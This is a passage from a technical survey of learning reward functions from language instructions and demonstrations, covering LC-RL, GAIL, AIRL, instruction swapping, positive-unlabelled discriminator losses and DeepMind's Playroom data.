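LC-RL computes rewards with a network that takes images and a command, rather than storing a separate number for each room. The same differences in visits adjust the network's parameters, so raising the reward for this kitchen also tends to raise it for similar views in other houses when the command mentions a kitchen.

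### Why training needs a map

Seven trajectories are easy to list, but 30 steps with four possible actions allow about 10¹⁸ sequences. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards to avoid listing them. With one move left and all rewards at zero, the agent can continue in two ways from the bedroom, three from the hall and two from the kitchen. That makes seven from the start, so the first move goes to the kitchen with probability 2/7. When the rewards are not zero, each continuation is weighted by the exponential of its return. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to add up the expected visits, beginning at the starting room.

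LC-RL needs the dynamics of every training house, such as the fact that the bedroom's only door opens onto the hall, because its backward pass uses the outcome of every action. The algorithm computes the optimal policy with Q-iteration, an exact planning method, and then counts visits with a forward pass. Fu and colleagues chose exact planning to separate language learning from the difficulties of reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

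The finished reward model takes only the agent's current view and the command, so it can score an agent in a house that nobody has mapped. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on those scores. Fu and colleagues compare this to training a robot in a known laboratory and then using the reward elsewhere.

### The houses and the commands

Fu and colleagues took houses from SUNCG, a collection of simulated indoor scenes, and divided each into a grid. The agent could step forward, turn left, turn right or interact, which picked up an object within a metre or dropped the one it was carrying. It saw four small images, one for each compass direction, in which every pixel had a label such as "bed" or "cup". The reward model therefore had to connect words with labelled objects but did not have to recognise the objects by their appearance.

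A fixed grammar generated the commands, which Fu and colleagues describe as natural language, in two forms, "go to X" and "move X to Y". The reward model converts the command into one vector and the four images into another, multiplies the two element by element, and turns the result into a single score. Its image network keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the picture, which suits detecting objects. Replacing this step with a fully connected layer reduced success on new tasks from about 50% to 38%.

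The dataset had 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts. About half the tasks were navigation, and the rest involved moving an object. The training set had 1,004 tasks with ten demonstrations each, sampled from an optimal policy computed with the true reward. One test set had 236 new combinations of objects and places in the training houses, and the other had 173 tasks in new houses. The agent had 30 steps to finish each task.

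### Success with an exact planner

Fu and colleagues first tested LC-RL's reward by computing its optimal policy exactly, using a full map of each house. They compared LC-RL with behavioural cloning, AGILE, a version of GAIL that also used exact planning, and a reward model trained directly on the true reward. The last gives an upper bound but would not be available in practice. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

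| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL with exact planning | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Regression on the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

Cloning did badly even though it learned from the exact probabilities of the optimal policy's actions. A command like "move the cup to the bathroom" doesn't give the bathroom's location, and the cloned policy had to act in each new house without practising there. LC-RL's planner had the whole map. LC-RL's advantage over cloning therefore comes from both a better account of the goal and much more information about the house.

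The comparison with AGILE is uneven too. Fu and colleagues trained AGILE with DQN (a deep Q-network), which learns the value of each action from experience rather than from a map. AGILE never completed a task that involved moving an object. On navigation in new houses, however, it reached 30.6%, not far below GAIL with exact planning (35.4%) and LC-RL (39.4%). Its low overall score may be due more to DQN than to its reward model.

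GAIL with exact planning is the fairest comparison, because it differs from LC-RL mainly in how it learns the reward. The two tied on the training tasks and were within about two points of each other on new tasks in the same houses. In new houses LC-RL led by eight points, or about 14 of the 173 tasks. Fu and colleagues averaged three runs but gave no error bars, so this is moderate evidence that the IRL reward generalises better, though the discriminator's reward was also useful.

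Besides confusing objects or places, LC-RL's reward models often rewarded the agent when it had reached the destination with the object but had not yet put it down. This was probably partly because the reward model, unlike the cloned policy, had no input for whether the agent was holding something. Fu and colleagues say that this error shows in much lower success on moving objects than on navigation. Their figures are less clear, since LC-RL did better at moving objects on new tasks in familiar houses (56.7% against 47.8%). But the model trained on the true reward did better at moving objects than at navigation in all three sets, and LC-RL fell further short of it on moving objects than on navigation. In new houses, the shortfall was 38.5 points for moving objects and 22.9 for navigation.

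### Learning from the reward by trial and error

An exact planner doesn't work in an unmapped house, so Fu and colleagues also trained DQN agents on the learned rewards, with and without reward shaping. Shaping adds a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The potential Φ can be any function of the state, and adding the term never changes which policy is optimal. They set Φ to the best return obtainable from each state, so that the agent was rewarded immediately for a step in the right direction. The percentages for new houses were as follows.

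| Reward | Exact planner | DQN with shaping | DQN alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL | 36.4 | 14.9 | 8.0 |
| Regression on the true reward | 65.7 | 57.5 | 9.2 |

Without reward shaping, an agent trained on LC-RL's reward did no better than the cloned policy. DQN also failed with the reward model trained on the true rewards, so much of the difficulty was exploration. An agent that moves at random will hardly ever pick up the right object, carry it to the right room and drop it there within 30 steps.

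Shaping nearly solved the problem for the regressed reward but not for LC-RL's, so LC-RL's reward must have had a further fault. Fu and colleagues observed that it contained noise, in the form of small bumps unrelated to the command. Their explanation is that these bumps don't affect the optimal policy as long as there is a large reward at the goal, so IRL tends not to remove them. But an agent that is still learning may never find the large reward, and the bumps then guide its behaviour. For instance, if the goal gives a reward of 10 and a spot by the window gives 0.1 per step, a planner goes to the goal, but an agent that has only found the window can collect up to 3 by standing there for 30 steps. The result with shaping also needs a qualification, because computing the shaping potential requires the map that DQN was meant to do without.

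Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in a simpler setting in *BC-IRL*, where they trained rewards on four demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a square. Maximum-entropy rewards were high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere, so an agent starting somewhere new had little to guide it. This happened even when they computed Z exactly, so poor approximation of Z was not the cause. Agents trained on one such reward did get close to the goal when given three times as much practice.

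Szot and colleagues' alternative adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it by reinforcement learning copies the expert's actions more closely. The reward therefore has to be useful in the states the agent passes through while learning. In a test where a robot arm had to reach targets well outside the demonstrated region, new policies trained on this reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for those trained on a maximum-entropy reward and 35% for a cloned policy used without further training.

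### Can a discriminator serve as a lasting reward?

Fu and colleagues say GAIL did worse in new houses because its discriminator does not correspond to the true reward. Two of them, Justin Fu and Sergey Levine, had made a related argument in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), where they called GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward because its scores end up uniform. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), still trains the policy and discriminator against each other, but builds the discriminator so that a reward can be extracted from it.

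The idea came from *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), which proved that a form of maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to adversarial training if the discriminator also receives the probability that the policy assigns to its own behaviour. In AIRL the discriminator is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where f is a learned function and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of the action. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). When the agent matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, as in GAIL. But D can equal one half only if exp(f) equals π(a | s), so f must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. The classifier's output is flat, while the function inside it still contains information about the task.

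That information may not transfer, because f scores actions by what the expert would do in the training environment. Fu, Luo and Levine give an example with three states. From the starting state, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. The agent receives a reward of 1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. A substitute reward of 1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b produces the same behaviour, so the two rewards can't be distinguished from demonstrations. If a change in the environment swaps the destinations of the two actions, the original reward leads the agent to choose b, which now goes to A. The substitute still rewards a, so the agent keeps going to B.

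AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h have the form of reward shaping and can absorb whatever depends on the training environment's dynamics, so the part to keep is g, which depends only on the state. Fu, Luo and Levine proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if training reaches its optimum and three conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action in a given state must have only one possible outcome, and all states must be linked, either directly or through a chain of other states. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. A connected grid where the agent can also wait meets the third condition, because each cell leads both to itself and to its neighbours.

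"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested AIRL by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In a maze whose wall had moved, a policy trained on a reward that depended only on the state scored −8.8 (higher is better), almost as good as the −8.5 from the true reward. When the reward also depended on actions, the policy scored −31.2. On a simulated four-legged robot with two legs disabled, a policy trained on the state-only reward still crawled forwards and scored 130, less than half of the 316 from the true reward. The action-dependent reward led to a score of −41.

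GAIL did badly in both tests, but Fu, Luo and Levine transferred only its policy, without retraining it. The experiment shows that a state-only reward transfers better than an action-dependent one or a fixed policy, but not how well a new agent would do if trained on GAIL's discriminator.

The direct evidence on that question is mixed. In the house experiments, a planner using GAIL's discriminator as its reward completed half of the new tasks in familiar houses, so the reward cannot have been completely flat. AGILE's frozen discriminator also helped its agent adapt when red squares could no longer move. That discriminator takes only states as input and trains on filtered negatives, so it was partly protected against both problems that AIRL addresses.

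Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found in *EvIL* that rewards from GAIL-style training often failed to train a new agent even in the original environment. They attribute this to how training alternates between the policy and the reward. Classical IRL finds the best policy for each new version of the reward, so it repeatedly tests what an agent trained from scratch would learn from the reward. GAIL and AIRL change the policy only a little each time, and the discriminator can lose what it learned about the mistakes of earlier policies, which a new agent makes again at the start of training.

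Sapora and colleagues improved retraining considerably by keeping all past trajectories as training data, averaging several discriminators and occasionally restarting the policy. So a discriminator can work as a reward for new agents, but ordinary adversarial training doesn't guarantee this. This may also be why the version of GAIL with exact planning did so well on familiar tasks.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite later studies in which AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, and critics who consider its condition about linked states too idealised. Zhang and colleagues replace this with a condition on the rank of the matrix of transition probabilities, and argue that large environments nearly always satisfy it. They blame the poor results on the reinforcement learning algorithms used with AIRL, and report much better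 transfer when one algorithm is used to learn the reward and another to train on it. However, their main calculation treats the transition probabilities as random and lets any state follow any other, whereas an agent in a house can only move to an adjacent square.

Demonstrations from several environments can remove some of the ambiguity about the reward. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one expert can be enough if the dynamics change only slightly, but transfer to any dynamics requires at least two experts acting under sufficiently different dynamics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the conditions for each demonstration, which reduced the number of demonstrations it needed by up to a factor of five.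 LC-RL may have benefited similarly from training in many houses, but Villin and colleagues' guarantees assume that the environments share one set of states, which different houses do not.

### Instructions written by people

Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, tried these methods on images of real buildings. Their dataset, Room-2-Room, has 7,189 routes through 90 indoor environments. Each route has three instructions written by people, averaging 29 words. An attempt succeeded if the agent stopped within three metres of the goal. Exact planning was not practical at this scale, so they trained LC-RL's reward with AIRL and a learner that gathered its own experience.

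Without its planner, LC-RL succeeded 21.6% of the time in buildings absent from the training data, compared with 25.3% for AGILE and 30.0% for behavioural cloning. The instructions probably helped cloning, since many describe the route as well as the destination, and a policy that follows directions needs less information about the layout. Even so, the three methods ranked in the reverse of their order in Fu and colleagues' new houses, which suggests that LC-RL's success there depended heavily on exact planning.

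Zhou and Small's method, LangGoalIRL, reached 35.7%. It trains a second network to write an instruction for any trajectory, then uses that network to pair the agent's own attempts with new instructions. When the generated instructions appeared only among the discriminator's positive examples, the discriminator learned to recognise their wording and gave high rewards whatever the agent did. Including generated instructions among the negative examples as well fixed this.

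The generator also let the agent practise in new buildings without an expert. Zhou and Small used behavioural cloning to train a policy that moves as the experts tend to but takes no instructions, then used it to produce 15,000 walks through the unfamiliar buildings. The generator produced an instruction for each walk, and these pairs served as demonstrations. The instruction-following policy and the reward model both continued to learn during a million further steps of practice, and the success rate in those buildings rose to 49.1%.

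## When the agent's successes are labelled as failures

GAIL, AGILE and Zhou and Small's method all train a discriminator to treat everything the agent does as a failure. This labelling becomes less accurate as the agent improves. AGILE compensates by discarding the agent's highest-scoring states, but this depends on guessing how often the agent fails. Żołna and colleagues measured how much harm these false negatives do, and found a way to make negative examples that stay negative however good the agent gets. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, kept the agent's behaviour in the training data but treated it as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

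### Judging a whole episode

Żołna and colleagues worked in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it and receives instructions that look like ordinary English. They used four levels of increasing difficulty, each set in a single room. In GoToRedBall, the instruction is always to go to a red ball. In GoToLocal, the agent has to go to an object such as "the yellow key". In PickupLoc, the instruction can also identify an object by its position relative to the agent at the start. In PutNextLocal, the agent has to put one object next to another.

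The last view of an episode is not enough to judge success on the two harder levels. PickupLoc requires memory of the starting position. In PutNextLocal, a green ball beside a red key looks the same whether the agent carried the ball to the key or the key to the ball, but only carrying the ball to the key satisfies "put the green ball next to the red key". The discriminator is therefore a recurrent network, which reads the observations and actions one step at a time and keeps a running memory. It gives the whole trajectory τ a single score D(c, τ). The policy receives a reward of −log(1 − D) only at the end of the episode.

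Żołna and colleagues also tried training the discriminator on incomplete trajectories, using the expert's as positive examples. This lowered plain GAIL's success rate on PutNextLocal from 94.9% to 85.0%. They suggest that the start of an expert's demonstration is hard to distinguish from a failed attempt, so it makes a poor example of success.

### How a discriminator comes to rely on quirks

Once the agent succeeds nearly every time, success no longer distinguishes it from the expert. The discriminator can then lower its loss only by finding incidental features of the expert's data, and the agent's reward comes to depend on those features.

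In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby. The discriminator separated expert from agent perfectly by memorising where the blocks started in all 100 human demonstrations. It gave these demonstrations scores close to 1 but scored 25 new ones from the same source below 0.5, as if the agent had produced them. When the agent's training episodes began from the same block positions as the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell expert from agent, and the agent did much better.

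The paper's method, TRAIL, addresses this by penalising the discriminator whenever it can distinguish expert from agent in the first ten frames of an episode, before either has done anything relevant. Weakening the discriminator in general would not solve the problem, because it needs the blocks' positions to detect whether the arm has lifted one. On the task with extra blocks, TRAIL raised the best average reward in the first 12 hours of training from about 30 to about 180, out of a possible 200.

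A discriminator can also rely on incidental differences between expert and agent while the agent is still unskilled. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a GAIL agent played a simulated table game badly even though its training looked stable, with the discriminator right 55–60% of the time. The discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball, which is useful, but it may have distinguished expert from agent by the size of their actions alone. False negatives are therefore one of several causes of uninformative rewards, and measuring their share of the harm requires an experiment that changes only the false negatives.

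### Measuring the harm

Żołna and colleagues ran that experiment with a diagnostic they call oracle filtering, which uses BabyAI's hand-written reward to find the agent's successful episodes and remove them from the discriminator's negative examples. The agent never receives this reward, so any improvement over plain GAIL comes from removing the false negatives.

They first found how many demonstrations behavioural cloning needed to succeed more than 99% of the time: 125,000 for GoToLocal, 354,000 for PickupLoc and 250,000 for PutNextLocal. They then repeated training with an eighth and a sixty-fourth of each set (a sixty-fourth is about 3,900 demonstrations for PutNextLocal). The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The last row is for the method described in the next subsection.

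| Method | GoToLocal, 1/64 | PickupLoc, 1/64 | PutNextLocal, 1/64 | PutNextLocal, 1/8 | PutNextLocal, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 67.3 | 65.2 | 26.8 | 77.9 | 99.9 |
| Plain GAIL | 52.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 | 80.8 | 94.9 |
| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5 | 98.2 | 66.7 | 93.1 | 97.4 |
| Swapped instructions and done detector | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

With the smallest datasets, plain GAIL did no better than cloning, even though its agent could practise in the environment. With oracle filtering, GAIL nearly solved GoToLocal and PickupLoc from the same demonstrations, so false negatives accounted for most of its failure on those two tasks.

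Mislabelled successes explain less on PutNextLocal. Żołna and colleagues write that oracle filtering solved every level with an eighth of the data, but it never met their 99% standard on PutNextLocal, even with all the data. Training stopped after 48 hours, so slow learning may be part of the reason. Still, their own method did much better in the same time without using the hand-written reward.

### Making negatives by swapping instructions

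Their method relies on the fact that a trajectory succeeds or fails only in relation to an instruction. If the agent has put the green ball next to the red key, that trajectory is a failure for "put the blue box next to the yellow ball". Żołna and colleagues pair each of the agent's trajectories with a different instruction c̃, chosen at random, and use the pair as a negative example:

L = −E_expert[log D(c, τ)] − E_agent[log(1 − D(c̃, τ))]

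The policy still acts on its original instruction. A more skilled agent now produces better negatives, because its trajectories show competent behaviour that doesn't match the instruction they are paired with. This may be why the method beat oracle filtering on PutNextLocal. Oracle filtering leaves only failed attempts as negatives, and these can differ from expert demonstrations in many ways unrelated to the instruction.

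A weakness of swapping is that the new instruction may mention an object that isn't in the room. The discriminator can then detect the mismatch from the first view and ignore what the agent does. Żołna and colleagues therefore add a second discriminator, the done detector. Its positives are complete expert demonstrations and its negatives are the same demonstrations cut short, all with their original instructions. Because the objects in the instruction are always present, the detector has to learn to recognise whether the task is finished. It trains on no agent data, so it has no false negatives. The agent's reward is the average of the two discriminators' rewards.

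With a sixty-fourth of the PutNextLocal data, swapping alone gave a success rate of 91.4%, and adding the done detector raised it to 98.2%. When Żołna and colleagues instead added a detector that compared agent with expert but ignored the instruction, the success rate fell to 59.4%, probably because the false negatives returned.

Another version swapped the instructions on the expert's trajectories rather than the agent's. The same trajectories then serve as both positives and negatives, so the discriminator can't use the expert's quirks to tell them apart. But it is also never trained on the agent's behaviour. With all the PutNextLocal data, this version reached only 53.1%, apparently because the agent exploited the discriminator's mistakes. Adding the done detector raised this to 99.6%.

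The results also depend on letting the agent end its own episodes. Żołna and colleagues gave it a "done" action and added the same action to the end of every demonstration. Using an eighth of the data, their full method succeeded on 99.6% of PutNextLocal episodes with this action and 15.9% without it. On GoToLocal, the figures were 99.7% and 63.8%. They attribute the benefit to shorter episodes, which give the agent more attempts for the same number of steps. Another likely reason is that the discriminator scores the whole trajectory. Without the action, an agent that finishes early has to keep moving, so its trajectory ends with a long stretch of behaviour that no demonstration contains. On PutNextLocal, it may also undo its work.

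Swapping is impossible when a task has only one instruction, as in GoToRedBall. Plain GAIL reached 78.5% there with the smallest dataset and oracle filtering reached 99.7%, so false negatives do harm on this task too. Żołna and colleagues got around the limitation by training on GoToLocal, which includes the red ball instruction among many others. With the same total number of demonstrations, the agent reached 98.9% on the red ball task. This works only if someone can collect demonstrations of related tasks.

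Developers of robot reward models now routinely train with swapped instructions. *RynnValue* (2026) replaces the instruction in 10% of its training samples and trains the model to report the mismatch, and *Robometer* (2026) sets the progress target to zero when correct behaviour is paired with the wrong instruction. Unfinished tasks are a separate difficulty, as they were in BabyAI. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tested several models on a small set of mismatched videos and instructions. When the video stopped before the task was complete, Robometer's progress estimates were off by an average of 32.7 points out of 100, compared with 7.3 for the paper's own model.

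*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, points out that each way of constructing negatives teaches the reward model only one distinction. Swapping teaches it to recognise which task the robot is doing, and cutting teaches it to recognise whether the robot has finished. Neither produces examples of a robot finishing the right task carelessly, and the survey finds that artificial negatives under-represent such subtle errors of quality and safety. Real failures include these errors, which is a reason to keep the agent's own attempts in the training data.

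### Treating the agent's data as a mixture

Xu and Denil kept those attempts by borrowing from positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, which trains classifiers on known positives and unlabelled examples. They treated the expert's examples as positives and the agent's data as unlabelled, and assumed that a share η of the agent's data were successes.

For any set of examples X, let R¹(X) be the average loss if every example in X is labelled a success, and R⁰(X) the average loss if every example is labelled a failure. With the usual logarithmic loss, these are the averages of −log D and −log(1 − D). If the labels were known, the discriminator would minimise

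η R¹(successes) + (1 − η) R⁰(failures)

The expert's examples can stand in for the successes, but nobody has marked the failures. However, the agent's data contain both kinds in known proportions, so

R⁰(agent) = η R⁰(successes) + (1 − η) R⁰(failures)

Rearranging this, and again using the expert's examples for the successes, gives

(1 − η) R⁰(failures) = R⁰(agent) − η R⁰(expert)

Everything on the right can be computed without knowing which of the agent's attempts succeeded.

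Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 attempts succeeded, so η = 0.4. The discriminator is already good: it gives every success, whether the agent's or the expert's, a score of 0.9, and every failure 0.2. Labelled as a failure, a success costs −log 0.1, or 2.30, and a real failure costs −log 0.8, or 0.22. The agent's data as a whole cost

R⁰(agent) = 0.4 × 2.30 + 0.6 × 0.22 = 1.05

GAIL would include this full amount in the discriminator's loss, and 87% of it penalises the discriminator for recognising successes. PU learning subtracts η R⁰(expert) = 0.4 × 2.30 = 0.92. The remaining 0.13 comes from the 60 real failures, which contribute 0.6 × 0.22.

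The subtraction lets a flexible network reduce its loss by memorising the expert's examples. If the network raises their scores to 0.999, the loss for labelling them as failures is −log 0.001, or 6.91 each. The estimated loss on the failures becomes 1.05 − 0.4 × 6.91 = −1.71, although an average of positive losses cannot be negative. The total loss falls sharply even though the network is no better at recognising failures, and it can keep falling without limit as the scores approach 1.

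Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, found that neural networks do overfit in this way, and proposed putting a floor under the estimate. In Xu and Denil's version, the discriminator minimises

L = η R¹(expert) + max(−β, R⁰(agent) − η R⁰(expert))

where β is a small tolerance, which they set to zero when learning from demonstrations. (When they write this out in logarithms, they accidentally exchange the expert's and the agent's data in the second term.)

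The floor removes the gain from memorising but doesn't reverse it, so Kiryo and colleagues' training algorithm adds a corrective step. Whenever the estimate from a batch falls below −β, the algorithm pushes it back up by raising scores on the agent's data or lowering them on the expert's. A discriminator that scores every expert example high and every agent example low keeps triggering this step. To avoid it, the discriminator has to score roughly a share η of the agent's data as highly as the expert's.

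The result therefore depends on η. In the example, setting η to 0.2 instead of 0.4 raises the discriminator's estimate for the failures from 0.13 to 0.59, and the excess again penalises the discriminator for recognising successes. Setting η to 0.6 lowers the estimate to −0.33, and the corrective step can then raise the scores of real failures from 0.2 to about 0.54 before the estimate returns to zero. AGILE's filter requires the same kind of guess, since assuming that 25% of the agent's states are failures amounts to setting η to 0.75.

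### Results on simulated robots

Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated robot arm. The arm had to lift a toy banana or stack a red cube on a blue one. The discriminator saw only camera images, while the policy received exact positions so it would learn quickly. The expert, a policy trained on the true reward, supplied 50 demonstrations for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking.

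All versions of GAIL came close to the expert on walking. On lifting, plain GAIL overfitted from the beginning and learned nothing. Random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness, made GAIL work, but the PU version learned faster and ended near the expert's level. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The PU version did much better than GAIL but stayed below the expert.

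Xu and Denil also tested the discriminators on demonstrations held out of training. As the agent learned to lift, GAIL's discriminator classed fewer of these as successful, while still classing all its training demonstrations as successful. The PU discriminator classed both sets as successful throughout and rejected recorded failures. The share of the agent's data that it classed as successful rose to about 0.5, the value assumed for that share (η). Xu and Denil count this as correct, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because training pushes the share towards η, whatever its value.

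In a harder test, the other objects on the table had different shapes in the expert's images than in the agent's. A discriminator could separate the two sets by these shapes alone, but the PU version still did better than GAIL. Labelling all of the agent's data as failures would have contradicted the assumption that half of it showed successes.

A larger comparison was less favourable to the PU loss. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks and compared the PU loss with general ways of preventing a discriminator from overfitting. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, did best overall. The PU loss beat it only on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. On the four easiest tasks, GAIL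 did very well without any such measure.

These results fit the explanation that the discriminator memorises quirks. Human demonstrations contain pauses and individual habits that it can memorise. Xu and Denil, unlike Orsini and colleagues, also used camera images, which contain incidental details it can memorise too. Two tasks are too few to confirm the explanation, though. The PU loss was also unusually sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

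### Learning from stored attempts

The same loss works when a robot cannot practise and has only recordings. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) call their version ORIL. For each of four tasks with a simulated arm, they took 8,000 stored episodes, about a quarter of them successful. They used between 161 and 298 of the successes as demonstrations and left the rest of the episodes unlabelled.

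ORIL trains a reward model on the two sets with the PU loss, uses it to score every stored state, and trains a policy on the scored data. The policy copies a recorded action only if a second network, trained on the learned rewards, predicts a higher return from that action than from the policy's own choice. The table shows average returns on two of the tasks, where the maximum return per episode is 400.

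| Training | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Cloning all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Reward 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward without PU loss | 173 | 232 |
| ORIL | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The third row shows what would happen if a discriminator memorised the demonstrations completely and treated every other success as a failure. On the sliding task, this performed worse than either form of cloning. Learning the reward with ordinary safeguards against overfitting recovered most of the lost performance, and the PU loss added 24% on sliding and 11% on stacking.

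ORIL was also less affected by bad data. When Żołna, Novikov and colleagues doubled the recordings for a walking task by adding poor episodes, ORIL's return hardly changed (829 before, 836 after), while the return from cloning all the data fell from 396 to 248. They set η to 0.5 throughout, about twice the share of successful episodes in the arm data. This suggests a rough guess at η can be good enough, at least when the recordings are fixed.

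Later papers use PU learning in other settings. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) uses the non-negative loss for agents that learn to reach many goals from stored data. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) applies PU learning to language models, treating a large model's answer as the positive example and a small model's attempts as unlabelled.

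### What each remedy has to assume

PU learning needs an estimate of the agent's success rate, η, but that rate changes during training. If η stays at 0.5 while the agent goes from always failing to succeeding 90% of the time, the discriminator is too lenient at first and too strict at the end. Old failures in the stored experience slow the change but don't prevent it. Xu and Denil acknowledged that a fixed η is not strictly correct, and used different values for different tasks: 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. They found these values by search, which requires an independent way of measuring success. If the rate is uncertain, a high guess is probably safer. In tests on image and text data with values up to 20% off, Kiryo and colleagues found that underestimates generally did more harm than overestimates.

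The derivation also assumes that the expert's successes look like the agent's. If the agent finds a different way to do the task, subtracting the expert's average loss doesn't cancel the loss on the agent's successes, even when η is exactly right. This matters most for an agent that improves on its expert.

Swapping instructions does not require a success rate, but it needs many distinct instructions that rarely hold at the same time. Exchanging "go to the yellow key" for "go to the red ball" is safe, but a robot that has tidied the table has probably also put the cups away, so swapping "tidy the table" for "put the cups away" would probably create a new false negative. The risk grows as the language gets richer and people word the same request in different ways. Someone would then have to check for overlapping instructions, which requires some of the language understanding that the reward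 model was meant to learn.

The done detector needs demonstrations that end when the task is complete. BabyAI's demonstrations do, but people stop less precisely. In the human demonstrations that Orsini and colleagues used, the demonstrators decided when to stop. Some may have stopped before the door was fully open, and some of the hammering attempts probably failed. A done detector trained on those recordings would learn to treat a half-open door as a completed task. It would also learn little from an instruction with no natural end, such as "keep the ball away from the dog", because every moment of a good demonstration is equally successful.

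## Human demonstrations as a reward in a simulated playroom

In most of the experiments described so far, a program wrote the instructions and another program was the expert. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group had people type instructions to each other in their own words and carry them out in a simulated room, then trained a discriminator on the recordings. An agent could not learn from scratch with the discriminator's reward alone, but the reward improved an agent that was also learning to copy people.

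### Setters and solvers

The simulated room, called the Playroom, is L-shaped and contains toys, shelves and furniture, which change from one episode to the next. Two players share it, a setter and a solver. The setter receives a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looks around, and types an instruction that suits the room. The solver carries it out, steering a simple robot with a keyboard and mouse. For some prompts, the setter asks a question instead, such as what colour something is. The episode ends after two minutes, or earlier if the setter is satisfied or sees that the solver has failed.

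The group recorded 610,608 episodes averaging 55 seconds, or just over a year of play. They contain 320,144 different messages from setters, many of them ambiguous. In one episode, the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver instead lifted a blue keyboard near the same table. The group counts this as a success because the keyboard also fitted the instruction.

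A hand-written reward could not cover this range of requests, and it was unreliable even for simple ones. The group wrote six test tasks with fixed wording and programmed scoring, which it used to evaluate agents but not to train them. For "put the X near the Y", the program required the two objects to come within a metre of each other. People passed this test only 65% of the time. According to the group, people's sense of when they had finished did not always match the programmed definition.

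### Why the discriminator ignores actions

The Playroom discriminator receives about one second of images from the solver's camera, together with the instruction and anything the solver has just typed. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, it does not receive movements or grabs. Its positive training examples are recordings of human solvers, and its negative examples come from the agent's own behaviour. It estimates the probability that a person produced the sequence, and the policy receives the usual GAIL reward at every step.

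Leaving out actions made the discriminator's input simpler. It also divided the work between two kinds of training. The frequency with which an agent produces a state-action pair is a product of two factors:

p(s, a) = p(s) π(a | s)

Behavioural cloning trains the policy to choose as people do in the states people reach. The discriminator rewards the agent for reaching those states. This lets the agent practise recovering from its own mistakes, which cloning does not.

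Some independent evidence supports concentrating on states. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour and Zemel, 2019) found that, on simulated control tasks, matching the expert's distribution of states contributed most to IRL's advantage over cloning. But matching states does not in general guarantee expert-like behaviour, as *Learning from Observation* (2025) points out. For example, an agent carrying toys from the shelf to the bed may pass through much the same states as one carrying them from the bed to the shelf. The Playroom discriminator can distinguish these two because a second of video shows which way a toy is moving, but it cannot check the order of steps that are further apart in time.

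The agent's training also gave little weight to distant rewards. It acted 15 times a second with a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward one second away counted for about a fifth of an immediate one, and a reward two seconds away for about 4%. People took 28 seconds on average to complete a task, so a reward given only at the end would have had almost no influence on the agent's first actions. The discriminator therefore had to reward intermediate behaviour, such as approaching the right toy. The agent probably learned the longer plan mostly from behavioural cloning.

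This reward also differs from AGILE's because the Playroom discriminator learns what a person carrying out the instruction looks like from one moment to the next, whereas AGILE's reward model learns what a finished task looks like. People failed in about 7% of the instruction-following episodes, and the recordings include clumsiness and lapses of attention. The discriminator treats all of this as expert behaviour. The group acknowledged that imitation alone does not distinguish human skill from human error.

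### Keeping irrelevant detail out of the reward

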